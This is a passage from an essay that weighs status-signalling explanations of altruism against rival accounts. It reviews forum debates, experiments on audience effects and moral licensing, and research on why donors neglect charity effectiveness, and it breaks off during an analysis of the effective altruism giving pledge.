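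Ape in the coat accepted this and distinguished the "boring" idea that status is one motive among several, and matters more to some people than to others, from the "exciting" idea that all human behaviour is essentially status-seeking. Only the boring idea makes predictions, and the exciting one seems credible because people confuse it with the boring one. Another commenter added that status can explain some of the variation in people's behaviour without being the biggest factor.

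Even modest claims about status become hard to refute if people adjust them after every counterexample. In *Not all signalling/status behaviors are bad*, a LessWrong discussion, one member suggested that people lose status by visibly trying to improve. The member had once proposed a workshop to aspiring science-fiction writers, most of whom were horrified because they believed true talent could not be taught. Someone else pointed out that commentators praise tennis champions for training hard. The member answered that success makes whatever champions do look good. A third person said that people often complimented them on having practised. The member replied that this was different because those people had noticed the improvement first, and that a 25-year-old might still count as a child at work.

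Each answer is reasonable, but if all of them are accepted, little evidence could have refuted the original suggestion. The same member also proposed a better test, which was to find out whether top players lose their peers' respect if they visibly practise more than the others without yet getting better results. If they don't, that would count strongly against the theory.

### An argument about moral movements

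A similar dispute took place on the EA Forum. Chappell (2023), in *Doing Good Effectively is Unusual*, argued that very few people care about the general good as such. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing member of LessWrong, replied that evolution should lead us to expect this. He wrote that humans have morality so that they can win their "local virtue/status game", or at least not lose it. He was puzzled that anyone tries to be impartial at all.

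He concluded that effective altruists should be more sceptical when people say they are committed to doing the most good, because even a sincere commitment may not last once the people around them admire something else. He also concluded that effective altruists should build and test an explicit model of how status affects moral movements.

A commenter, JWS, objected that writers on LessWrong never define status or point to evidence for it, and use it as a "magic word" that can explain everything. JWS noted that one of the works they cite most is a book about improvised theatre. This complaint is fairer about LessWrong than about the idea itself, since psychologists such as Anderson and colleagues define and measure status. JWS was also worried by Wei Dai's remark that people avoid talking about status because it makes them look bad. If talk about status is taken as evidence that it is real,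 and silence as evidence that people are deceiving themselves about it, then nothing anyone says could count against the explanation.

Wei Dai answered that he had other reasons for thinking status explained behaviour. He found it hard to explain without status why moralities vary so much between communities, and why people sometimes abandon their values and communities sometimes become extreme without any new argument for doing so. Another commenter, titotal, thought that status played only a small part. On titotal's account, moralities vary because people grow up in different cultures and mostly believe what those cultures teach them. People fail to live up to their values because they have other desires and limited willpower, like someone who thinks eating meat is wrong and gives in to a burger. And a group may become extreme because its moderates leave.

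Suppose, for example, that the views of five members score 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 for extremity, an average of 5. If the mildest member leaves, the average rises to 6. If the next mildest then feels out of place and leaves too, it rises to 7. The group has become more extreme although nobody in it has changed their mind. Wei Dai and titotal could settle this part of their disagreement by following individual members over time. If status is responsible, the people who stay should become more extreme themselves.

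The commenter prisonpent objected that Wei Dai's explanation of morality through status games treated natural selection as acting mainly on individual organisms, and treated human social life as fixed while morality evolved. Prisonpent accepted that biologists have to simplify, but said they also have to show that their simplifications don't matter for the question at hand. On this view, impartiality has no separate evolutionary explanation, just as algebraic geometry has none. People support impartial benevolence because they think it is correct, because it makes them feel good, because it is respectable enough where they live, because it shows that they are willing to cooperate, and for other reasons, in proportions that vary from person to person. Wei Dai conceded that his opening claim had been too strong.

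### Five tests

Prisonpent thought nobody could work out those proportions for everyone at once. It is more practical to take one behaviour in one group and ask five questions about it.

1. Do people behave as the explanation supposes?
2. Would people without the quality find the behaviour harder or less rewarding?
3. Does the behaviour change with the audience?
4. Does it stop, or at least diminish, once people have shown the quality in another way?
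5. Did anyone make the prediction before seeing the result?

The statistician Andrew Gelman thought that Hanson had failed the first of these in his 2009 sketches of political types. Hanson had written that conservatives support low taxes so that people who have worked hard can show off what they earned, and that liberals support gay marriage because they want everyone officially to respect gay people as much as straight people. He said he was not at all confident in these portrayals, and that they did not describe people's conscious reasons. Gelman, who studies American public opinion, doubted that many people thought this way, consciously or not. He preferred to describe each side by its position on a trade-off. In his account, most Americans want both low taxes and good public services, and conservatives are those who think more services would not be worth the extra tax.

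A reader pointed out that Gelman had misread Hanson, who was describing how activists won respect for gay people in general, not for the activists themselves. Another reader doubted that trade-offs could explain why people's opinions on unrelated subjects go together. When a third asked what new predictions each account made, Gelman admitted that he had none.

His main complaint was about description. Hanson's sketch of the conservative already contains the motive it should help us discover, because nobody has observed conservatives wanting low taxes "so that" people can show off. It is safer to describe what people do in terms they would accept, as one of Gelman's readers proposed, and only then look for a motive.

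Asking whether a behaviour is hard to fake can rule signalling out (unless people evolved a taste for the behaviour when it was harder to fake), but it seldom gives much reason to believe in signalling, because a behaviour can be hard to fake without being a signal. For example, giving away a tenth of one's income is harder for people who don't care about strangers, but it would be just as hard for them if every donor gave in secret and so could not signal anything to others.

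### What the rivals predict

Suppose members of a group give a tenth of their income to charity. They may do it to show that they are generous. They may do it out of sincere concern for the people they help, or because they overestimate what the charities achieve. They may be conforming to the people around them. The group may attract people who were already generous, which is self-selection. Or members may give more because they learned something, such as how much a small sum can do in a poor country.

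| Explanation | A careful description should show | Is giving harder for people who don't care? | If nobody could find out | Once others know they are generous | A prediction to write down in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Donors let the right people know | It must be, unless they gain less from it | They give less | They give less | A new way to prove generosity reduces giving |
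| Sincere concern | Donors care what the money does | Probably | No change, unless their example mattered | No change | Private news that a charity fails makes them switch |
| Error | Donors hold false beliefs about results | Not necessarily | No change | No change | Correcting the belief in private changes their giving |
| Conformity | Donors give about what others give | Not necessarily | Less, if they feared disapproval | No change | Giving falls when they learn that others give less |
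| Self-selection | Donors gave before they joined | Probably | No change | No change | People give much the same before and after joining |
| Learning | Giving rises after donors learn something | Not necessarily | No change | No change | The same information has the same effect on outsiders |

Only signalling predicts that people will give less once others know they are generous. Conformity is the easiest rival to confuse with signalling, because people who fear disapproval also behave differently when nobody can see them. *Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (2025), a meta-analysis, starts from the observation that norms affect giving only some of the time. One way to distinguish conformity from signalling is to tell unusually generous donors how little others give. Conformists should then give less, while donors who want to stand out have no reason to reduce their giving to the average.

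The explanations can also combine. If a group attracts people who want to look generous, self-selection explains why its members differ from outsiders, and signalling explains why they give.

### Does an audience change what people do?

People sometimes behave differently around others for reasons unrelated to reputation. *Being watched* distinguishes audience effects from social facilitation, in which people perform better merely because others are there. Triplett first noticed this effect in 1898, when he found that cyclists rode faster against one another than against the clock. An experiment on signalling therefore has to do more than put people in a room together. Ideally, it should also change what onlookers would learn about them.

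In a 2009 study, Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier asked 161 Princeton students to press two keys alternately for up to five minutes, and gave a small sum to charity for each pair of presses. Some students worked in private, while others knew they would have to tell the others in the room how much they had raised. Students working for the Red Cross, which most students on campus liked, averaged 900 pairs in public and 517 in private. The sum per pair shrank as the number of pairs rose, so a student who pressed 900 pairs instead of 517 raised less than a dollar more.

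Other students worked for the National Rifle Association, which most students on campus disliked. They pressed far fewer keys, and about the same number in public as in private. So the students in the Red Cross group were not simply showing off how fast they could type, and the presence of other people was not enough to make students work harder.

The researchers also let some students earn money for themselves as well as for the Red Cross. Pay makes the signal ambiguous, since onlookers can't tell whether someone is working for the charity or for the money. In private, pay raised effort from 517 pairs to 737. In public, effort fell from 900 to 814, a difference that could be due to chance. Students could have worked faster, since others who could earn a large bonus for speed averaged 1,290. Signalling explains why pay motivated students only when nobody was watching. Concern for the Red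 Cross doesn't explain this, although it might explain why students worked without pay.

A follow-up at an MIT gym, where 151 people cycled for various charities, gave weaker support. Pay added about half a mile to the distance people cycled in a private room and nothing in public. But unpaid cyclists did not clearly go further in public than in private, and the researchers had offered pay only in the later weeks instead of assigning it at random.

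Who is watching may matter too. *Social image, observer identity, and crowding up* (2025) reports a field experiment in which 670 high-school students put in more effort when someone could observe them. Among the younger students, an acquaintance had more influence than a friend. This fits signalling, since a friend has less to learn about them, though the paper calls its findings partly exploratory. Rewards also worked differently than at Princeton. They stopped at a cap, yet they increased observed students' effort beyond it. Perhaps carrying on after the money has run out shows especially clearly that one isn't doing it for the money.

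Karlan and McConnell (2013), in *Hey Look at Me*, tested public recognition on people who were giving their own money. Volunteers telephoned 4,168 past donors to Dwight Hall, a service organisation at Yale that prints the names of larger donors in its newsletter. A random quarter heard only a request for $100. The others also heard that the newsletter would list donors of at least $100, donors of at least $500, or both groups. Mentioning the newsletter raised the proportion who gave by 2.7 percentage points. Since 13% of the whole sample gave, the rate rose from about 11% to nearly 14%.

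Gifts of $100 or more rose by only 1.8 points, so some of the extra donors may have given too little to have their names printed. There was also little sign that people raised a gift just enough to get onto a list. Karlan and McConnell suggest that donors may respond to the idea of recognition without calculating how to get it. The callers could also explain the result, because they knew which script they were reading and could have tried harder with the more interesting one. The researchers had no way to check this.

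Donors might also welcome publicity because it lets them set an example. Karlan and McConnell tested this in a laboratory, where 94 students divided $5 between themselves and a health charity three times. All of them knew that the experimenter would write their name and second donation on a board. For some this happened before the third round, when it could still influence the others, and for the rest it happened at the end. Students who could set an example gave 72 cents more in the second round, but they had also given more in the first. Adjusting for that reduced the difference to 13 cents, which could easily be chance.

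In the published version of their study (2014), Karlan and McConnell wrote only that the pattern was "more consistent" with a wish for a good image than with a purely altruistic wish to motivate others. *Public Recognition and Fundraising in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, concludes that recognition works because people want to raise their own status and not because they want to influence others. That conclusion is too strong, because the sample was small and, with about five students in each session, nobody could set an example to more than a handful of people. Someone who announces a pledge to thousands of readers has much better reason to think about the example she sets.

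Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 effects from studies of 788,164 people to estimate how large audience effects usually are. They found an average correlation of 0.141 between being observable and being helpful or generous. If half the people in a study gave and half were observable, a correlation of that size would mean that about 57% of the observable people gave, compared with 43% of the rest. The average was 0.170 in laboratories and 0.077 elsewhere, and the lower figure would mean about 54% compared with 46%.

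Audience effects are therefore common, but most of the generosity in that example would remain without an audience. The average effect was larger when people's choices could affect how others treated them later (0.248 against 0.119), as we would expect if they were protecting their reputations. It was also larger in repeated games than in single ones. Audience effects may therefore be larger in a community whose members meet for years and depend on one another for jobs than in a telephone appeal.

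### When people have already proved themselves

Psychologists use the term moral licensing for a tendency to behave less well after doing something good. For example, a volunteer may feel entitled to drop litter on the way home. This may be because she has proved to herself that she is a good person, or because she has proved it to other people and can now relax a little without losing their good opinion. Only the second explanation involves signalling, and it implies that people should behave less well mainly when others can see what they do.

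Rotella, Jung and colleagues (*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, 2025) looked for this pattern in 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. On average, a good deed reduced people's later good behaviour by 0.65 standard deviations when they knew that others would see their choices, and by 0.13 when nobody was watching. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they put the two figures at 0.51 and about zero. Someone trying to feel virtuous should be equally satisfied in private, so the difference favours the reputation explanation.

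This evidence favours the signalling explanation only slightly. Only 11 of the results, from 546 people, came from experiments in which others clearly observed the participants, and the corrected figure of 0.51 could plausibly lie anywhere between 0 and 0.79. The experiments with observers may also have differed from the rest in ways unrelated to observation.

This test is hard to apply to long commitments. A woman who has given a tenth of her income for fifteen years has surely convinced her friends that she is generous, but if they would notice her stopping, she may have to keep giving to keep that reputation.

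### Predictions made in advance

Hanson's method begins with puzzling behaviour and finds a motive to fit it. This is a reasonable way to get ideas, but a motive chosen because it fits the facts gets little support from those same facts. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down their prediction first, as Rotella and colleagues did before their analysis. They later changed their statistical methods and explained why, and the methods they had originally planned gave consistent results.

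Stating predictions also makes failures visible. Bradley and colleagues expected people to be most generous in front of peers who could reward or punish them, but passive observers, who only watched, had the largest effect. They also expected observers to have more influence when participants had earned the money they were giving away, but found no clear difference. They later suggested that participants might have worried about meeting a passive observer outside the laboratory. That may be right, but it is a new hypothesis that needs a separate experiment.

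Registration helps only if it comes before the study. Karlan and McConnell (2017) date their study's entry in a public trial registry to April 2017, but the entry lists October 2010 as the end of the work, so it can't show what they expected to find.

### How far one result should change a judgement

Members of a community can make predictions without running an experiment. Suppose a woman spends her evenings answering newcomers' questions on a forum. Her friend thinks she does it either mainly for the credit or mainly to help, and that helping is twice as likely to be the main motive. His odds on signalling are therefore 1 to 2, a probability of one third.

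The forum then announces that it will hide the names of people who answer questions for a month. Before the month begins, he writes down how likely she is to answer far fewer questions than usual. If she does it for credit, he puts the chance at 60%. If she does it to help, he puts it at 20%, since she might be busy or might miss the thanks. At the end of the month he finds that she has answered half as many as usual, and multiplies his odds by these chances:

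(1 × 0.6) : (2 × 0.2) = 0.6 : 0.4

The probability that she writes her answers for credit has risen from 33% to 60%. He then learns that newcomers find them useful. He would have given this a 90% chance on either explanation, so the odds become 0.54 to 0.36 and the probability stays at 60%. Learning this doesn't help him decide why she writes.

Had she answered as many questions as before, he would have had to lower his probability that she wanted credit. The chance of no large drop was 40% if she wanted credit and 80% if she wanted to help, which gives odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. He could not have called her steadiness countersignalling and counted it in favour of his theory, because an explanation that makes a drop more likely also makes the absence of a drop less likely. This is the best answer to the complaint about watches, but it depends on committing to the numbers beforehand.

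Leaving out a rival can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose he had also considered conformity, the possibility that she might answer less during the month because other people did. If he starts with odds of 1 : 2 : 1 on credit, helping and conformity, and thinks a drop is 60% likely under conformity, as it is under credit, the drop changes the odds to 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.6. The probabilities of credit and conformity both rise from 25% to 37.5%. To tell them apart, he would have to find out whether she cut back more than everyone else did.

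### Why a motive does not make a claim false

Even if an observer were certain that someone answers newcomers' questions for credit, the newcomers could find out whether her answers are correct only by checking them. Ape in the coat gives the example of people who believe there is a lion across the river. They tend not to cross, and they tend to belong to the group that doesn't cross. Saying "there is a lion" may well show loyalty to that group, but there may still be a lion.

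Accusations about motives can take over a conversation. Ape in the coat describes someone who proposes a policy and is accused of virtue signalling, after which the discussion turns from the policy to signalling. In another case, one person points out a flaw in another's reasoning, and the other replies that they are only after status. Such accusations are hard to answer because they are always true in a sense, since every public act reveals something. A participant in the LessWrong discussion about practising warned against shouting "signalling!" as "a fully general counterargument", meaning one that works equally well against any claim, true or false.

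Critics of effective altruism sometimes question its supporters' motives. The philosopher Leif Wenar wrote that Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, seemed to want to be a hero. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique of Effective Altruism* objects that Wenar had no evidence for this. But even if Ord had admitted it, readers would not have learned whether the charities he recommends save lives.

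Claims about the speaker's own motives are an exception. If a man says he doesn't care what his friends think of his donations, evidence that he does care shows that he is wrong.

Motives also matter when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. If the man would praise a charity whether or not it was any good, because his friends admire it, his praise is no evidence that it is good. Listeners who discover this should believe what they would have believed if he had said nothing, rather than conclude that the charity is bad. But if his friends check figures and think less of anyone who gets them wrong, his wish to impress them is a reason to trust him more.

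## Why ordinary charity neglects effectiveness

Most donors don't check figures, and neither do their friends. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) cites a 2015 survey in which only 38% of American donors had done any research before giving, and 9% had compared charities. Yet in a 2010 survey, 90% of donors called effectiveness one of their key criteria for choosing a charity. One donor in that survey said that "giving to charity should be the easy thing in my life".

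Some charities can do far more good than others with the same money. Training a guide dog in a rich country costs up to $50,000, which could instead fund up to fifty cataract operations, at about $1,000 each, that reverse a severe loss of sight. Hanson thinks that donors neglect such comparisons because they mainly want to show that they are kind, and comparing results is a poor way to show it. His critics think that donors are mistaken about how much charities differ, or have little reason to find out.

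### What Hanson thinks real helpers would do

Hanson told 80,000 Hours that donors rarely look for evidence of results and that charities rarely have any to offer. Donors also spread their money over many charities. Someone who only wanted to help would give all her donations to the best charity she could find, since an ordinary donor's gift is too small to change how much the charity needs the next one. A well-paid lawyer who serves in a soup kitchen could do more good by spending those hours on legal work and paying several other people to serve.

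Hanson suggests that donors want to show empathy so that people around them will expect their help in times of need. A friend in trouble can explain her problem and tell you what would help. She gains little if you search the world for the person in greatest need, because that person is unlikely to be her. She may even worry that you will put strangers first.

This explains who the audience is and what it wants, but not why an unfeeling person couldn't send the same signal by giving the same amount. Hanson's answer may lie in his claim that feelings show involuntarily in a person's voice and posture, which makes them hard to fake. If so, giving should be most convincing when friends can watch the donor react to someone in need, which they can't do when the donor gives to a malaria charity by standing order.

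Hanson describes three things that people would do more often if they mainly wanted to help. The first is to wait. He thinks a real helper would save when young and give most at about 40 or 50, when people are most productive and have more money, knowledge and useful contacts than they had at 20. But he thinks people are keenest to give time and money when they are young. His explanation is that people make most of their friends, and find most of their partners and colleagues, early in life, so empathy first shown at 60 comes too late to attract many of them.

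Hanson offered no figures for this pattern, and a student's enthusiasm may be easier to notice than an older person's bank transfers. People also have reasons to start young besides display, since a person who postpones all her giving for twenty years may find she no longer wants to give.

A helper could also wait much longer by leaving money to grow after her death. Hanson puts the long-run return on shares and property at 5% a year and says that money then doubles about every 13 years, which would multiply it by 1,024 in 130 years. (At exactly 5%, it doubles about every 14 years and would multiply by about 570.) Benjamin Franklin left money to Philadelphia on roughly these terms, requiring the city to invest it for a century and then spend it over the next. The money went towards apprenticeships.

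Investing money to give away in the next century is a poor display of empathy because nobody can see the people it will help, so the donor can't be responding to their distress. Friends may also doubt that someone who promises to give later will do it. Hanson concedes that a binding arrangement would remove this doubt, though the gift would still seem abstract. But it isn't clear that people should invest for the next century, so the fact that few do is weak evidence about their motives. Effective altruists have argued for years about whether to give now or later. If the cheapest ways of saving lives disappear as poor countries grow richer, a donor who waits may find far less use for the money, even if it has grown greatly.

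### Marginal charity

Hanson's third, less familiar suggestion is that people could do some good by moving slightly away from the choices that are best for themselves, in the direction that benefits others. Hanson (2012) points out in *Marginal charity* that the prices, qualities and quantities people choose to suit themselves are usually not the best for everyone else.

His example is a developer who would make the most profit from a building of 12 storeys, when 14 would be best for the world. Near the top of a curve the ground is almost flat, so building 13 storeys instead of 12 hardly reduces the profit. Suppose that going x storeys above 12 costs the developer $10,000 × x² in profit and benefits other people by $40,000 × x. One extra storey costs $10,000 and brings others $40,000. A second adds another $40,000 for others but costs a further $30,000, and a third would cost more than it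 brought. The benefit per dollar of lost profit is

40,000x ÷ 10,000x² = 4 ÷ x,

which grows without limit as x shrinks. If the developer only made the building slightly larger, by a tenth of a storey's floor space, the loss would be $100 and the benefit $4,000.

Few charities can match the forty dollars of benefit that marginal charity can produce for each dollar given, yet hardly anyone practises it. According to the EA Forum's *Marginal charity*, Simler and Hanson suspect this is because it looks just like self-interest. Passers-by can't tell whether the owner of a 13-storey building gave up profit for the neighbourhood or expected 13 storeys to be the most profitable height, so the building is not a reliable signal of generosity.

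The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, offered the simpler explanation that most everyday adjustments do too little good to be worth the effort of working them out. Hanson replied that people make thousands of choices and can adopt general policies, such as leaving for work five minutes earlier to avoid adding to the traffic, or being a little nicer to everyone. Wiblin's objection still seems right for most people, although it is weaker for companies, which calculate such things anyway. Hanson also needs to allow for how few people have heard of marginal charity. To test his explanation, researchers could teach the idea to two groups of managers and give one group public credit for the profit they gave up. If the lack of credit is what puts people off, that group should practise marginal charity much more than the other.

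### Why an audience might ignore results

Hanson's explanation concerns what a gift shows about the donor. Bethany Burum, Martin Nowak and Moshe Hoffman (2020) offer another, that observers don't reward effectiveness because they can't easily agree about it. They argue that people evolved, genetically or culturally, to give in ways that others reward. Social rewards tend to depend on behaviour that is clearly defined and easy to observe. Observers can all agree that someone gave to charity, but they may disagree widely about how much good the gift did.

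A small example shows why agreement matters. Suppose two friends hear about a gift. Praising it brings each of them 1 if the other praises it too, but costs her 2 if the other thinks it was foolish. Half of all gifts are effective, and each friend can tell which with 70% accuracy, independently of the other. When one of them thinks a gift is effective, the chance that the other agrees is

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

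Suppose two friends independently judge whether a donor chose an effective charity, and each is right 70% of the time. A friend who praises the choice gains 1 if the other agrees and loses 2 if not. They agree only 58% of the time, so praise brings her an average of 0.58 × 1 − 0.42 × 2 = −0.26, and she is better off saying nothing. If they instead praise people simply for giving, and each is 99% accurate about who gave, they agree about 98% of the time and praise brings each of them an average of 0.94. So even if both friends care about results and have some idea which charities achieve them, they have no reason to praise donors for choosing those charities.

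Burum and her colleagues tested their account in five experiments. In the first two, people paid more attention to effectiveness when helping themselves or their families than when helping strangers through a charity. An inability to think about numbers can't easily explain this difference, since people seem to manage when their own interests are at stake. But the difference doesn't show that rewards are responsible, because people take more trouble to help those they care about more, whether or not anybody is watching.

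The other three experiments studied the observers who reward givers. Observers did not reward givers more for being effective, or for other things that are hard for them to see, such as the amount given. These results support the theory more directly, but they don't explain why observers behave this way.

In one of the eleven studies in *The Sacrifice Halo* (Nemirow, 2022), participants judged volunteers who had worked different numbers of hours and fed different numbers of families. Both numbers affected how much participants admired the volunteers. In another study, participants judged candidates for "Recycler of the Month" or "Employee of the Month". Extra hours earned the recyclers more credit but not the employees, who gained more from better results. Inefficiency also made employees seem less competent, but not volunteers. Participants apparently took a volunteer's hours as evidence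 of warmth, as one would expect if they were looking for a generous friend.

Later studies compared people who gave effectively, people who gave ineffectively and people who gave nothing. Participants who saw all three side by side praised the effective donor somewhat more than the ineffective one. Participants who saw only one of them praised giving, and praised generous giving, but gave no extra credit for effectiveness. (Their praise for generosity sits awkwardly with Burum and her colleagues' finding about amounts, so whether observers notice the size of a gift may depend on how they learn about it.)

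People usually hear about donations one at a time, so effective donors may seldom get the comparison they need. But this finding also suggests a different explanation, which is that people are bad at judging any quantity in isolation. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found in 1992 that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than those in one part of the province. Schubert and Caviola explain that people become more sensitive to scale when they can compare options. Donors may therefore neglect effectiveness because their friends don't reward it, or donors and friends may both neglect it because neither knows whether feeding twenty families is a good result. Participants cared more about results when judging the employees, which counts against the second possibility.

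Nemirow's last two studies show when observers do care about effectiveness. Participants admired donors less if the donors had considered a more effective charity and rejected it. When participants knew about a better charity, they also thought less of a donor who had never heard of it, and even less of one who knew about it and ignored it. Observers therefore judge a donor less harshly if she doesn't know about a better charity, which gives her a reason not to look for one.

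A recent result fits less well with the idea that donors want an audience. *Factors impacting effective altruism*, a replication of 2011 research on biases in charity, also tested whether people prefer causes that would improve their reputation. It predicted that they would, even when the charities were equally efficient. Instead, the roughly 700 participants preferred to give anonymously, by a moderately large margin of about half a standard deviation. They may have realised that wanting publicity looks bad, but that is a guess made after the result.

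### How people judge a calculating helper

If observers merely ignored effectiveness, a donor could choose the best charity without harming her reputation. Schubert and Caviola think this is usually the case, and that the main problem is a lack of encouragement. But there is some evidence that people dislike how effective donors make decisions.

A 2015 model by Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak explains why people might distrust someone who calculates before helping. One player can check how much she would lose by helping another before she decides whether to do it. The other player sees whether she checked and decides whether to continue the relationship. Suppose I gain 1 each time you help me and lose 10 each time you don't, and you are seriously tempted not to help one time in five. If you check and give in whenever the temptation is serious, I can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 from each round,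 so I should leave. If you always help without checking, I can expect 1. I therefore have reason to leave as soon as I see you check, even if you help me that time.

Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand tested this idea in 2016 with two experiments involving money. In one, people could choose whether to find out exactly what helping would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long people spent thinking about the cost. People weighed the cost less when others could see how they reached their decision. Observers put more trust in those who helped without weighing the cost, and these helpers did turn out to be more trustworthy.

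However, a woman who compares charities wants to know how much her gift will do for other people, not whether she can get away with giving less. The experiments would apply to her only if her friends confused these two kinds of calculation, or reasoned that someone who calculates about strangers will also calculate about friends.

Montealegre and colleagues (2020) tested reactions to donors more directly in six studies with 1,961 participants. In one story, a fundraiser asks John to help Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who may starve. One version has him imagine how terrible her situation must be and donate. In the other, he wonders whether his money would do more good elsewhere, asks for statistics, learns that this charity is the most cost-effective, and donates. Participants thought the second John was more reasonable and competent, but had a worse moral character and was less desirable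 as a friend or partner. They rated people who gave nothing lowest.

People may be reacting partly to John's hesitation over a hungry child. But the researchers also asked about donors who only described how they would choose a charity, and people judged those who said they would calculate less favourably than those who said they would imagine themselves in other people's position. Most of the negative reaction disappeared when the donor showed empathy before he deliberated. So people may object less to the calculation itself than to the lack of feeling they infer from it, which is close to what Hanson's theory implies. However, the participants were judging strangers online from very short stories, whereas a real friend would have years of other evidence about whether John is kind.

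### Mistaken donors and contented donors

Schubert, Caviola and their colleagues asked ordinary people how much more effective the best charities for the world's poor are than the average one. Typical answers were between 1.5 and 2 times, while experts' average estimate was 100 times. A donor who believes the best charities are 1.5 times as effective would expect to lose only a third of her impact by giving to an average one, so doing little research is quite sensible given her belief, even though she loses 99% of her impact if the experts are right.

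Donors can misjudge how much charities differ in effectiveness without having a hidden motive. As shoppers, they get used to similar products having similar prices, because a company that charged a hundred times too much would lose its customers. Charities don't face this pressure, since few donors leave when results are poor. Many donors also judge charities by their administrative costs, which vary much less than results do.

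Hanson asks why donors, like patients and students, stay ignorant. Wiblin pointed out that many people become teachers or doctors because these jobs seem obviously helpful, and some change their plans when they learn of something better. Hanson answered that GiveWell's recommendations still influence only a small part of the world's giving. That is true, but most donors had probably never heard of the recommendations. In two of Schubert and Caviola's studies, only 5 of 170 participants could name a charity that experts consider highly effective.

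The economist Paul Niehaus has proposed a reason for donors to stay ignorant that doesn't depend on an audience. In his model, donors value what they believe they have achieved. Someone who buys a bad phone finds out when it breaks, but someone who pays for a useless well in another country may never find out. If she believes her gift did 10 units of good when it really did 2, she feels as satisfied as if it had done 10. An accurate report would reduce her satisfaction and couldn't improve a gift she has already made. Before giving, she might still want to compare charities to find one she could feel even better about. But if a charity's brochure can give her that feeling for free, she has little reason to pay for better evidence.

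*Evaluation-aversion and obstacles to considering charity impact* adds that people are less willing to evaluate charities than purchases, investments or public policies, and seem to avoid information that might make them feel compelled to give. Hanson could say that they are avoiding knowledge that would make them look bad, whereas in Niehaus's model they avoid knowledge that would make them feel bad. Donors who give in secret should therefore be as incurious as other donors if Niehaus is right, but less so if Hanson is right, unless evolution gave people a habit of incuriosity that persists in private.

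### What happens when people learn the facts

Mistakes seem to be only part of the problem, since accurate information does not fully solve it. In one experiment that Schubert and Caviola describe, people divided $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. Of those who did not know the experts' estimate, 37% gave everything to the effective charity, compared with 56% of those who learned that it was 100 times as effective. The information apparently persuaded about 30% of those who would otherwise have split their money (19 out of 63). The rest still gave some to a charity that they knew would do a hundredth as much good with it.

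Information about effectiveness made a larger difference when people weren't given particular charities to choose from. When 167 participants were asked where they would send $1,000, none chose a charity that experts rate most highly. Another 207 first read a short explanation of effectiveness with a link to GiveWell's list, and 41% of them chose one. Some may have thought the researchers wanted this answer, but it seems that many people don't object to effective charities and don't know which ones they are.

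People who already have a favourite charity are harder to persuade to give to a more effective one. Caviola and Joshua Greene asked 1,039 Americans to name their favourite, then told them about a highly effective programme that gives children pills against parasitic worms. When participants had to choose one of the two, 82% stayed with their favourite. When they could also split the money equally, 51% did, and only 3% gave everything to the deworming programme. Many participants cared enough about effectiveness to share the money, but most would not abandon a charity they loved.

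Experiments on the wording of fundraising letters seem more discouraging, but they test whether evidence raises money for one charity, not whether donors would move their money to a better one. Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood (2017) added scientific evidence of results to letters from the charity Freedom from Hunger. Overall, it made no difference to whether people gave or how much. Among recent donors, those who had given large amounts became more likely to give again, while those who had given small amounts gave less.

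Misconceptions therefore explain a good deal of ineffective giving, perhaps more than Hanson allows, but they can't explain why so many people stick to their choice after learning the facts. Jonathan Berman and colleagues (2018) also found that most people still preferred to give to cancer research after being told that arthritis research was more effective. Participants said that a donor *should* follow her heart, even though the more effective charity would do more good. But most said that the president of a medical research centre should choose arthritis research. They understood effectiveness and expected it from someone whose job was to get results.

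This fits the idea that donors neglect effectiveness because nobody expects it of them, but it doesn't show that they choose charities to impress people. A man whose mother died of cancer may give to cancer research because he misses her, and would do the same if nobody knew. His friends' approval may permit his choice without being his reason for it.

A better experiment would vary separately what the donor knows and what her friends know. If she is only mistaken, a private correction should be enough to change her giving. If she values the belief that she is helping, a private correction should also work, but she should avoid hearing it when she can. If she wants her friends' admiration, she should change her giving most when she knows that they have seen the same figures and will hear where she gave. Nemirow's findings suggest that her friends would judge her differently, but not that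 she would change her giving in response.

### A different audience

Effective altruists have an audience that can agree about effectiveness. Many of them read the same charity recommendations, so a member who hears where another gives has a fair idea what the others will think of it. In the example of the two friends, suppose a shared list raises each friend's accuracy from 70% to 95%. They now agree about 90% of the time, and praising an effective gift brings each of them about 0.7 instead of costing her 0.26. (If they both trust the list, they will agree just as often when it is wrong.)

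Schubert told the podcast Clearer Thinking that effective altruism is raising the norm of effectiveness within its own community, while the wider norm is that people should give to whatever they feel for. A woman who moves her donations from a local hospice to a deworming programme may therefore seem cold to her relatives but admirable to other effective altruists. If she cares what those effective altruists think, she can gain standing through the kind of giving that Hanson calls a poor display of empathy.

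When a donor's friends admire effective giving, her choice of an effective charity is weaker evidence of her motives. Hanson suggests that some effective altruists are "sincere nerds", who pursue the stated aims of charity because they find its unspoken social rules hard to follow. Others may give effectively because it earns them status among their friends. If a donor who seeks status in this way finds good evidence against a charity her friends admire, she has reason to keep giving to it until they have read the evidence too.

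## Pledges, sacrifice and spending in effective altruism

Hanson (2015) challenged the audience at EA Global, effective altruism's main conference, to consider whether their altruism was anything more than social signalling. The 10% Pledge is a good case for examining this question, because everyone who signs it makes much the same commitment and Giving What We Can has studied how many of them keep giving.

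### When a pledge shows who cares

Suppose two people each earn £40,000 a year and are thinking of pledging a tenth of it, £4,000 a year. One is committed to helping strangers and values the good her £4,000 would do at £2,800, so her net cost is £1,200. The other cares little about strangers and values the same good at £400, so his net cost is £3,600. Each will pledge only if the standing it brings is worth more to them than their net cost.

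| Standing is worth | Committed donor's net gain | Uncommitted donor's net gain | Who pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | −£200 | −£2,600 | Neither |
| £2,500 | £1,300 | −£1,100 | Only the committed donor |
| £4,000 | £2,800 | £400 | Both |

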